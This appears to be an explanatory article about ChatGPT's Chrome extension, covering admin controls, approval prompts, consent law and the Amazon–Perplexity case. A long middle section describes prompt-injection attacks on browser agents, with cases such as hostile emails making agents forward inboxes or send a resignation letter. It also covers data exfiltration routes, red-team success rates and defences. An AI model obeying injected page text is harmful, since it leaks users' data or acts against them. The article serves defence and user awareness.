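- **Websites.** They can allow all sites except those they block, or block all sites except those they allow. If two rules conflict, the block wins.
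- **Files.** They can block uploads to a site, downloads from it, or both.
- **Debugger access.** They can block "full CDP access", which gives ChatGPT more of the browser's developer tools.
- **Approvals.** They can set how long approvals last and stop employees from saving "Always allow" choices, either for individual sites or across all sites.

The site rules apply to an origin, which combines a site's host with its protocol and port. An employer can allow or block Gmail, but cannot allow its inbox while blocking the window for writing an email. Even if the employer allows a site, the employee may still have to answer ChatGPT's request for approval.

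Administrators have to choose between requirements and defaults. Employees cannot relax a requirement, but they can change a default within the limits the requirements set. The order of the policies also matters. Suppose a company-wide baseline policy blocks the payroll site, and the recruitment team has its own policy higher up the list. If the team's policy is set to "Stops after match", OpenAI's software skips the baseline for recruiters, and the payroll site is not blocked for them unless their own policy also blocks it.

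Digital Matters reports that OpenAI's browser site rules do not apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use instead of the extension. An administrator can close this gap by disabling Computer Use or by blocking browsers in its separate rules for applications.

OpenAI's administrator page is mainly about Codex, but OpenAI also names the ChatGPT extension on it. Digital Matters treats the site rules as applying to the extension generally. OpenAI does not mention the October sidebar on that page, so administrators should test a blocked site in the sidebar before relying on the rules.

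OpenAI says administrators can also turn off browser use, the built-in browser and Computer Use in a managed configuration file. From 8 October, they could also disable plugins for particular roles, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Because OpenAI sets up Chrome as a plugin, a company should be able to allow Chrome control for its sales team but not for payroll. Audit logs show changes to the Codex policies, which helps if someone removes a block by mistake. OpenAI does not present those logs as a record of what ChatGPT clicked.

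For organisations on other plans, Digital Matters recommends Chrome's own extension policy. Employers that manage their staff's browsers can use it to block the extension on sites such as a donor database or payroll system. Chrome enforces the block, so it does not depend on OpenAI's approvals or on how an employee answers a prompt.

### Emailing a contractor after comparing tabs

In one of OpenAI's October prompts, which Rijo reproduces, the user asks ChatGPT to look at all the open tabs, compare contractors and "draft an email to the one that fits my home renovation". The details below are invented.

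A user has Gmail, their bank and three contractors' websites open. ChatGPT remembers from an earlier conversation that the user can spend at most £18,000 on a new kitchen and that their house will be empty for the first two weeks of May. The user gives the prompt to Work mode.

1. **Chrome lets the extension work.** The user accepted the install permissions months ago, so Chrome shows no new prompt. Those permissions cover all five tabs, including the bank.

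2. **ChatGPT asks to use the websites.** The user allows the three contractors' sites for this chat. "All the tabs" also includes the bank, so ChatGPT may ask about that too, and the user declines.

3. **ChatGPT compares the contractors.** It chooses Alder Kitchens and finds an email address on the company's contact page. The page has the same host as the one the user approved, so ChatGPT doesn't need to ask again.

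4. **ChatGPT asks to use Gmail.** If the user has already put Gmail on the allowlist, this prompt does not appear. They should still check that the right Google account is open.

5. **ChatGPT writes the draft.** It enters the address and the message in Gmail. The user asked only for a draft, so ChatGPT should stop here and let them read it.

6. **The user asks ChatGPT to send it.** ChatGPT should now ask for confirmation, because it is about to send a message on the user's behalf. The user should check the address and the whole text before agreeing.

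If the user is working through an employer's account, a rule that blocks Gmail stops the task at step 4. The user cannot override the rule by approving the site.

The sequence is shorter if Alder Kitchens has a contact form instead of an email address. The user approved its website in step 2, so ChatGPT can fill in the form without asking to use another site. The only remaining prompt is the confirmation before submission.

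ChatGPT might use a connected Gmail app instead of the tab. In that case, the app's own permissions determine when ChatGPT can read mail or act for the user, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Someone who declines Gmail in Chrome may want to check whether they have also connected the Gmail app to ChatGPT.

### Four ways the email could go wrong

| Mistake | Install permissions | Website approval | Action confirmation | Administrator settings |
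|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT opens the wrong company's website | Would not stop it | Could stop it if the site is new | Would stop only a consequential step on the site | Would stop it if the rules block the site |
| It addresses the email to the wrong contractor | Would not stop it | Would not stop it | Could stop it if the user checks the address | Would stop it only by blocking Gmail |
| It includes the budget and the dates the house is empty | Would not stop it | Would not stop it | Might stop it | Could block an attachment, but not text typed into an allowed site |
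| It sends the email when the user wanted a draft | Would not stop it | Would not stop it | Should stop it | Would stop it only by blocking Gmail |

Suppose ChatGPT follows a search result to the wrong site, run by a different company called Alder Kitchen. Because the host is new, the user has a chance to notice the missing "s" in the approval prompt. They lose that chance if they have turned on "Always allow browser content". The prompt also doesn't help if ChatGPT opens the right site in the wrong account. Chrome would block the visit only if the user or their employer had already restricted the extension's access.

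An email may go to the wrong person if two of the contractors have similar addresses, or if Gmail suggests an old contact with the same first name. The user's approval of Gmail doesn't prevent this, because it covers messages to any recipient. A useful confirmation has to show the full address, because "Send this email to Alder?" would not reveal the mistake.

ChatGPT might share too much when it requests the quote. It might mention the £18,000 limit to explain what the user can afford, which gives the contractor little reason to quote less. It might also offer the two weeks in May as a convenient time for the work, which would reveal to a stranger when the house will be empty. The user kept their account balance out of the task by declining access to the bank's website, but these details came from ChatGPT's memory, not from a tab. Turning off memories would have kept them out. If ChatGPT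 treats the details as sensitive, it should list them in its confirmation, but it may treat a budget and a date as ordinary parts of a quote request.

**Unwanted send.** ChatGPT should stop before clicking "Send", both because the user asked for a draft and because sending needs confirmation. If it misses both reasons, Chrome will carry out the click, and the existing Gmail approval won't prevent it. To avoid relying on ChatGPT to stop, the user can compare the contractors and write the email in Chat mode, which can't click "Send". The user then has to copy the text into Gmail, choose the recipient and send it.

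## How hostile web pages can misdirect the agent

The mistakes in the contractor email were accidental, but a stranger can cause such mistakes deliberately by writing text that ChatGPT will read during the task. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works if ChatGPT wrongly treats the text as an instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their agents much harder to fool since 2025, but neither company says it has solved the problem.

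### How text on a page becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one stream of text. In a Chrome task, the stream contains OpenAI's instructions, the user's request and whatever the extension copies from the page. Markers show where each part came from, and OpenAI trains its models to put the user's request above any instructions in a web page. But the model has to apply that ranking itself every time, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

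Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types "delete all files" into a spreadsheet cell, the program only stores the words. AI browsers remove this separation, an expert told Fortune (2025) two days after Atlas came out.

Many instructions on web pages are legitimate, so OpenAI can't fix this by making ChatGPT ignore them all. In the conference registration, ChatGPT had to follow the message "Include your country code". A user may also ask it to follow the directions in an email. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker tries to make it judge wrongly.

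Anthropic gives an example with email:

1. The user asks Claude to draft replies to their messages.
2. Claude opens the messages. One comes from an attacker and contains an instruction that the user may never see.
3. The instruction tells Claude to forward the user's other emails to the attacker.
4. If Claude takes this for part of its task, it forwards them from the user's own account.

The attacker needs only the user's email address, not their password or a flaw in the mail service. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts as places where an agent may encounter hostile text. A trustworthy website can therefore contain untrustworthy content. For example, anyone can write to a Gmail address, and furniture shops publish their customers' reviews.

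When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned that hidden instructions could make the agent steal data from sites where the user was logged in, or take actions the user did not intend. An attack can also just change an answer. For example, text on a couch listing might make ChatGPT rank that couch first, and the user would have little reason to suspect the ranking.

### Why signed-in tabs raise the stakes

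An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. In Anthropic's example, an inbox meets all three conditions because it contains both the hostile email and the private ones, and has a "Forward" button.

The danger also exists outside browsers. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

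Both of ChatGPT's modes read text written by strangers. In Chat mode, an attacker has to get text onto a page the user has open or one ChatGPT finds through a web search. Work mode also follows links, so it can reach many more pages the user has never looked at.

Chat mode has access to less private data than Work mode, which can open any account with a signed-in session in that Chrome profile, subject to website approvals. Chat mode can use open tabs, saved memories and past conversations, but it can't click through to an account page that isn't open. However, if the user asks about all their tabs, the model's input may include both a bank statement from one tab and a hostile shop page from another.

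The modes differ most in how they can send data out. Chat mode can't press "Forward" or submit a form, but it may be able to send data in less obvious ways. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain information besides the destination, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If a model opens an address that contains the user's details, the website's owner receives them. OpenAI says it has built safeguards against this.

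Plugins are another route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Chat conversations in which the model can act through connected plugins. So someone who has connected a plugin that can send email can't assume Chat is harmless just because it can't operate tabs. Work mode can use all of these routes, plus the forms, message boxes and upload buttons on any website it is allowed to use.

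Removing any one of the three conditions would stop this kind of theft, but each removal has a cost.

| If ChatGPT could not | It could still | The user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Read text from strangers | Work with the user's own notes and files | All seven of OpenAI's October examples, since each involves a page that someone else wrote |
| Reach private data | Compare couches, check pricing pages and explain articles | Email, calendars, work accounts and answers based on memories |
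| Send data out | Read, compare and draft | Sending messages, submitting forms and updating shared documents |

For many tasks, private data is the easiest of the three to give up, but signed-in sessions are the main reason to use the extension instead of the built-in browser.

Even if users had to press every "Submit" button themselves, ChatGPT could still send information by opening web addresses, and some sites save the text that ChatGPT types into a form before anyone submits it. To prevent both, OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from opening new pages or typing into forms, which would remove most of Work mode.

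The three-part argument is about data theft. To make ChatGPT delete a file or buy something, an attacker only needs the agent to read the hostile text and have the power to act. The agent doesn't have to send private data anywhere. Logging out of most accounts helps against these attacks too, because ChatGPT can then act as the user in fewer places.

### What researchers found in Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025 after thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company warned that day that its safeguards would not stop every attack, and users soon posted attacks that worked. Fortune described a demonstration in which buttons on a web page secretly copied content to the clipboard, so a user could later paste something they had never copied. OpenAI gave the agent in Atlas its own clipboard, which addresses that particular problem.

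Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had explained too little in its launch post about how it was dealing with prompt injection. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then wrote on X that the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, in addition to Atlas's logged-out mode and its pauses on sensitive sites.

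By December, OpenAI had used an automated attacker, an AI model trained to break the agent in Atlas, to find a new class of attacks. The attacker proposes an injection, tests it in a simulator, and revises it based on how the agent would respond. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before criminals do.

In one of these attacks, the attacker puts a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the hostile email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

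OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reports experts' view that the risks are "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can read a page and decide what to do next, and an attacker exploits that ability. ITPro reported that the research firm Gartner had advised companies to ban AI browsers.

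Even after the hardening, the security company LayerX got Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers to bypass their own safeguards and leak credentials in June 2026, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026).

These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but they don't establish how often the attacks would have worked against ordinary users. They also involved older models and a different product. The extension has the same weakness because it too reads pages and acts on them, but attacks on it could now succeed much less often.

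### OpenAI's test results in 2026

OpenAI calls an attack direct when the user tries to make the model break the rules set by OpenAI or another developer. An attack is indirect when the hostile instruction comes from a third party, for example through a web page or email. Extension users mainly need protection from indirect attacks.

Models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger automated attacker of the same name and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concluded from the results for indirect attacks that agents still depend on the permissions and controls around the model.

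GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, narrowed that gap. In OpenAI's own test, its resistance to indirect attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

A cheaper model may be easier to fool. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in results OpenAI published on 7 October. Its failure rate of 2.87% is nearly 14 times Astra's, if the two tests were the same. The cheaper model available in Work mode at the time was GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have a different result. These figures don't apply to the newer GPT-6.2 models, which have their own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

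Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gave Astra a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents doing coding, computer use and other work with tools. The attacker's goal was to steal or destroy data, break into a system or move money. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over single attacks, while Gray Swan's 8.5% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts worked, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Gray Swan's figure is more relevant when an attacker can send more than one email.

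In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board that urged them to take harmful actions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but didn't follow the harmful instructions in any of them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate.

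OpenAI also measured how much it helps to give the model the confirmation policy, which sets out when to ask for approval. The test used realistic email, sales and project-management software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, but every task could be done safely.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
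|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For Astra, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions by more than a third but had no measurable effect on data leaks, possibly because a purchase is easy to recognise as a step that needs approval, while a leak may look like ordinary typing. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, and they mostly involve confusion rather than hostile text, so the rates don't measure the risk of prompt injection in Chrome.

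### Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic published its own test results when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying customers in August 2026. On its older test, no attack succeeded against its three newest models, even without added safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
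|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given in Anthropic's text | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given in Anthropic's text | 0.3% |

The figures are attack success rates. The rates without safeguards count only attacks that reached the model, since in some runs Claude never opened the page or message containing the hostile instruction. Anthropic checked every successful attack on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

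None of these figures measures ChatGPT. OpenAI uses different models and safeguards, and Anthropic did not run its attacks against OpenAI's extension. Comparing Anthropic's 0.3% with OpenAI's 0.21% does not show which product is safer, because the attacks were different. Anthropic's own results also vary with the test. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, an older model than Fable 5, on a set of known attack techniques.

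Better training accounts for much of the improvement. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The safeguards of November 2025 had hardly helped Opus 4.5, but the newer ones stopped all the remaining attacks on Opus 5.

Even when tests find a 0% attack success rate, some attacks may still succeed. If a company ran 1,000 independent attacks and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers may also find methods that the red-teamers did not try.

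### What a 0.3% success rate means

A rate of 0.3% is low for a single attack. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 0.3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

That is about 26%, or roughly one in four. With ten attempts it would be 3%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because attempts can resemble each other. Suppose three in every 1,000 attacks always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.3%, but an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has a 0.3% chance of succeeding at all. If the attacker instead tries 100 different attacks from the same collection, the chance is again about 26%.

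The true chance could also be higher, because an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, as OpenAI's automated attacker does. But defenders also learn, and may block a method after the first few attempts.

The 26% also applies to 100 attacks, and most web pages contain none, so a user who has ChatGPT read 100 ordinary pages faces a lower risk. The figure matters more to someone an attacker has singled out, or to a company whose staff receive many hostile emails.

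Attackers who don't care whom they hit have an easier job. If 10,000 agents each encountered one attack with a 0.3% chance of success, 30 attacks would succeed on average, even if the outcomes were correlated.

### The defences and what they miss

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks while still finishing the user's task, so a defender that refused everything would do badly. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

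GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. It also broke into a vending machine that an AI was running in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

Training makes known attacks less likely to succeed but may not protect against new ones. One class of direct attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. As OpenAI continued to train stronger attackers, it also found new threats. Each revealed a weakness in the previous model that the company could then fix.

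Anthropic uses detectors called "probes" to scan pages and emails for likely injections when Claude reads them. If a probe finds one, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. This can stop an attack before Claude acts on it.

A probe can miss an attack that doesn't resemble its training examples. It may also flag harmless text, such as a news article about prompt injection. If Anthropic made the probes very sensitive, users would get so many warnings that they might stop reading them. A probe helps little when it misses the attacks that also fool the model, as the 16.7% for Opus 4.5 shows.

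Claude in Chrome compares each action with the user's request, which should stop it from forwarding an inbox when the user asked only for draft replies. In December 2025, Google described a similar check for Gemini in Chrome, in which the checking model is given the proposed action but not the raw page, so hostile text is less likely to mislead it too.

A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can miss a harmful action that looks like what the user wanted. If the user asks ChatGPT to email a contractor and a hostile page supplies the wrong address, sending an email still matches the request. The check also needs a precise request. OpenAI warns users against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because almost any action could fit them.

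Under a rule in OpenAI's guide to site tools, instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions for the user. ChatGPT also reviews each use of a site tool before the website receives any information. That review doesn't cover clicking and typing in Chrome, where users depend on the ordinary safeguards.

**Limits on data moving between sites.** A browser maker can also restrict where an agent may take information. Google's design for Gemini in Chrome lets Gemini act on some sites and only read others, and tries to keep it away from sites unrelated to the task. This should prevent a hostile recipe page from sending Gemini to the user's bank.

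OpenAI's website approvals give some of this protection. But once the user has allowed both a mailbox and a supplier's website, they don't prevent ChatGPT from copying an email into the supplier's form. A stricter rule could stop that but would also interfere with OpenAI's example of collecting vendors from several tabs into a spreadsheet.

Restrictions on moving between sites cannot stop the attack in Anthropic's email example. The hostile message, the private emails and the "Forward" button are all in the same mailbox, so the agent can send the data out without visiting another site. Stopping the attack requires a check on the action or a confirmation from the user.

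The cloud browser and a separate Chrome profile also limit the harm a hostile page can do, because the agent can only reach accounts the user has signed in to there. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This protection works even when the model fails to detect an attack, though it doesn't make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions.

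### Vulnerabilities reported since May 2026

Security coverage from May to early December 2026 does not appear to report any incident or vulnerability in the ChatGPT extension itself. This is mildly reassuring for a product with millions of users, but researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, and they can report both security flaws and prompt injections privately through OpenAI's bounty programmes.

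In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in a similar product, Anthropic's Chrome extension, that let a malicious web page send Claude a prompt without the user seeing anything. An attacker could have stolen access tokens, read conversations with Claude or sent emails as the user. Researchers told Anthropic about the flaw on 27 December 2025, and the company fixed its extension. Arkose Labs, whose software the attack also used, had fixed that software by 19 February 2026.

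The extension accepted a prompt from the wrong sender, so Claude had less evidence that anything was wrong than in an ordinary prompt injection, where a model mistakes text on a page for the user's request. Developers can fix this kind of flaw by checking who sent the prompt, but training a model to treat web pages as untrusted doesn't solve it.

Other browser extensions can also issue false commands. In July, Manifold Security warned that a few lines of code could get Claude to perform tasks involving Gmail and calendars, according to *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026). Manifold had already alerted Anthropic several times.

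*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a wider problem that followed in September, in which a malicious extension could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. Chrome and Edge already had fixes, according to *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026), a report by the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. The ChatGPT extension is not among the five products, which could mean that the attack didn't work on it or that the researchers didn't test it. Either way, users have a good reason to remove extensions they don't need from the Chrome profile where they use ChatGPT.

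Flaws in ChatGPT itself can also affect people who use the extension, because their conversations may contain text from their tabs. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported one such flaw in September. In October, *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) described another, found by Parameter Labs. An attacker could create a shared ChatGPT link and use it to take private data from any signed-in user who opened it, or to act as that user. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison considered low for such a serious flaw.

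In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which display small web pages inside a conversation, had let crafted content send chat data out despite Lockdown Mode's restrictions. OpenAI has fixed this flaw too. This flaw and the one Parameter Labs found both involved HTML previews, not the Chrome extension, and neither required ChatGPT to control a tab. But if a user had asked ChatGPT about a bank statement, the exposed conversations could have included the statement's text.

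## What the user, other people and websites have agreed to

OpenAI's software usually asks the user for permission before ChatGPT uses a new website or sends a message in Chrome. Clicking "Allow" lets the task continue but doesn't prove the user understood the request. Other people whose messages are open in the tabs aren't asked, and some websites prohibit AI agents.

### Four ways of saying yes

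The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. These conditions cover personal data, not every click, but they are a reasonable test of what a user has agreed to in Chrome.

| What the user does | Informed? | Specific? | Revocable? |
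|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the extension | Partly. Chrome lists broad powers, not tasks | No. It covers almost every website | Yes, by removing the extension |
| Tags Chrome in a message | Partly. It is unclear which tabs ChatGPT will read | To one request, but not to particular tabs | Yes, by stopping the task |
| Always allows a website | Partly. The user can't foresee later tasks | To one site, but not to one account or action | Yes, for future tasks |
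| Approves one action | Yes, if the prompt shows the full details | Yes | Only until ChatGPT acts |

Installing the extension is the weakest evidence of consent, especially for people who accepted it in May as a programming tool. Approving a single action is much better evidence, but it is also the hardest to take back, because nobody can reliably recall an email once it's sent. A user can remove the extension at any time, but that doesn't retrieve page text that has already entered a conversation.

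Most private users give their permission freely, because they can fill in forms themselves. An employee whose manager expects them to use the extension has less choice. For this reason, European data-protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data.

### Whether people read approval prompts

The case for approval prompts depends on people reading them. Just before ChatGPT sends an email, the prompt can show the recipient and the text, and the user can refuse with one click. A warning at installation can't do this, because nobody knows yet what the email will say.

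The best recent evidence that users often don't consider permission requests carefully comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

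That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Most commands are safe, and if 97% of them were, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% too. To find out how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice coding environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

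Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers also paid less attention over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

These rates may not carry over to Chrome. A shell command is harder to understand than "Send this email to Alder Kitchens?", so ChatGPT's users might catch more mistakes. The testers may have been less careful because they were working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose, but they knew it was an evaluation, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, though the study's design is sound and the gap is large.

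ChatGPT users who get tired of permission prompts in Chrome can choose to always allow websites. Many Claude Code users have done much the same. Anthropic found that 62% of them had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Fewer questions and automated checks

People do object when a question is worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also come up less often and are easier to judge. In Chrome, asking users to approve the overall plan, and again just before sending an email, would probably protect them better than asking at every website.

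An automated check can handle the steps in between. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, hardly more than the automated check alone.

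Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

OpenAI's counterpart, auto-review, also stops some prompt-injection attacks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. With full access and no review, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review reduced this to 5.83%, while none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, not OpenAI's Chrome extension, and OpenAI has since released newer models and a newer version of auto-review.

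In the cloud browser, users can choose a similar compromise for website approvals. OpenAI says that under the "Auto approve" setting, ChatGPT reviews a site's address and asks the user only if the address seems unsafe.

Anthropic's automated check missed 116 dangerous commands in the experiment, and in normal use nobody would have been looking at those prompts. An automated check also can't consent for the user. In the conference registration, it could determine that a £240 pass fits the request, but not whether the employer is willing to pay for it. Someone who turns on automatic review agrees to a general way of working and may learn about a particular action only after it happens.

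That is a good tradeoff for opening pages and typing into drafts, but the user should still approve payments, messages and deletions. Anthropic makes a similar exception for its own product, recommending that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### People whose data is in the tabs

Suppose a friend emails the user about a divorce, and the user asks ChatGPT to help write a reply. The friend probably did not expect the email's text to go to OpenAI, which may train on it if the user's settings allow. The friend can't see or change those settings.

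The law does not necessarily require the friend's consent. The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household reasons, and this exemption probably covers the user here. It does not cover OpenAI, which has its own duties towards the friend.

Businesses don't get the exemption either. If an employee of a furniture shop asks ChatGPT to answer a customer's complaint, the shop needs a legal basis for using the customer's data. Consent is one of six possible bases, and the shop might instead rely on its contract with the customer, or on its legitimate interests unless the customer's interests outweigh them. The shop must also tell customers what kinds of companies receive their data, and sign a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf.

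OpenAI offers such a contract to business customers, and by default it does not train its models on their data. Personal accounts don't have those terms. An employee who opens a customer's complaint and asks a personal ChatGPT account for help may therefore cause the employer to break the law, even if nobody outside OpenAI sees the data.

The GDPR also requires businesses to use no more personal data than they need for a task. That rule is hard to reconcile with a prompt such as "look at all the tabs I have open" when one of those tabs is a customer database.

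In the conference example, Priya Nair probably expects someone to put her contact details on the registration form. If the brief also mentioned a nut allergy or a halal meal, that would need more care because it could reveal information about her health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly than contact details.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but some industries have strict rules. For example, a clinic generally needs a special contract with an outside service before sharing patients' records with it.

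Even where the law allows it, a confidentiality clause or company policy may also bar staff from sharing client files with any AI service the company hasn't approved. Staff can break such a rule in Chat mode just by asking about an open client record. On an unmanaged computer, the employer may have to rely on staff knowing the rule.

### Websites that refuse agents

A user who lets ChatGPT shop for them may be breaking terms they have already accepted from the shop. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent. Amazon told users in a pop-up that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon is also working to block agents from Google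 and OpenAI.

Amazon's main legal dispute is with Perplexity, over the agent in the Comet browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet hid its identity, put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery.

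Amazon sued Perplexity days later. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and said they endangered users' choice of AI assistants.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, both aimed mainly at hacking. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization". The case therefore raised the questions of who accesses Amazon's computers when Comet shops there and whether the customer's permission is enough.

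On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge considered Comet's access unauthorised even if the customer had allowed it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

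On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, cancelled the order. Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly.

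The judges left open whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal, because they thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

Perplexity had compared its agent to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an autonomous agent does much more, and noted that Perplexity itself had said its agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Smith did not choose between the comparisons. The opinion also finds Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's expert described only one security risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

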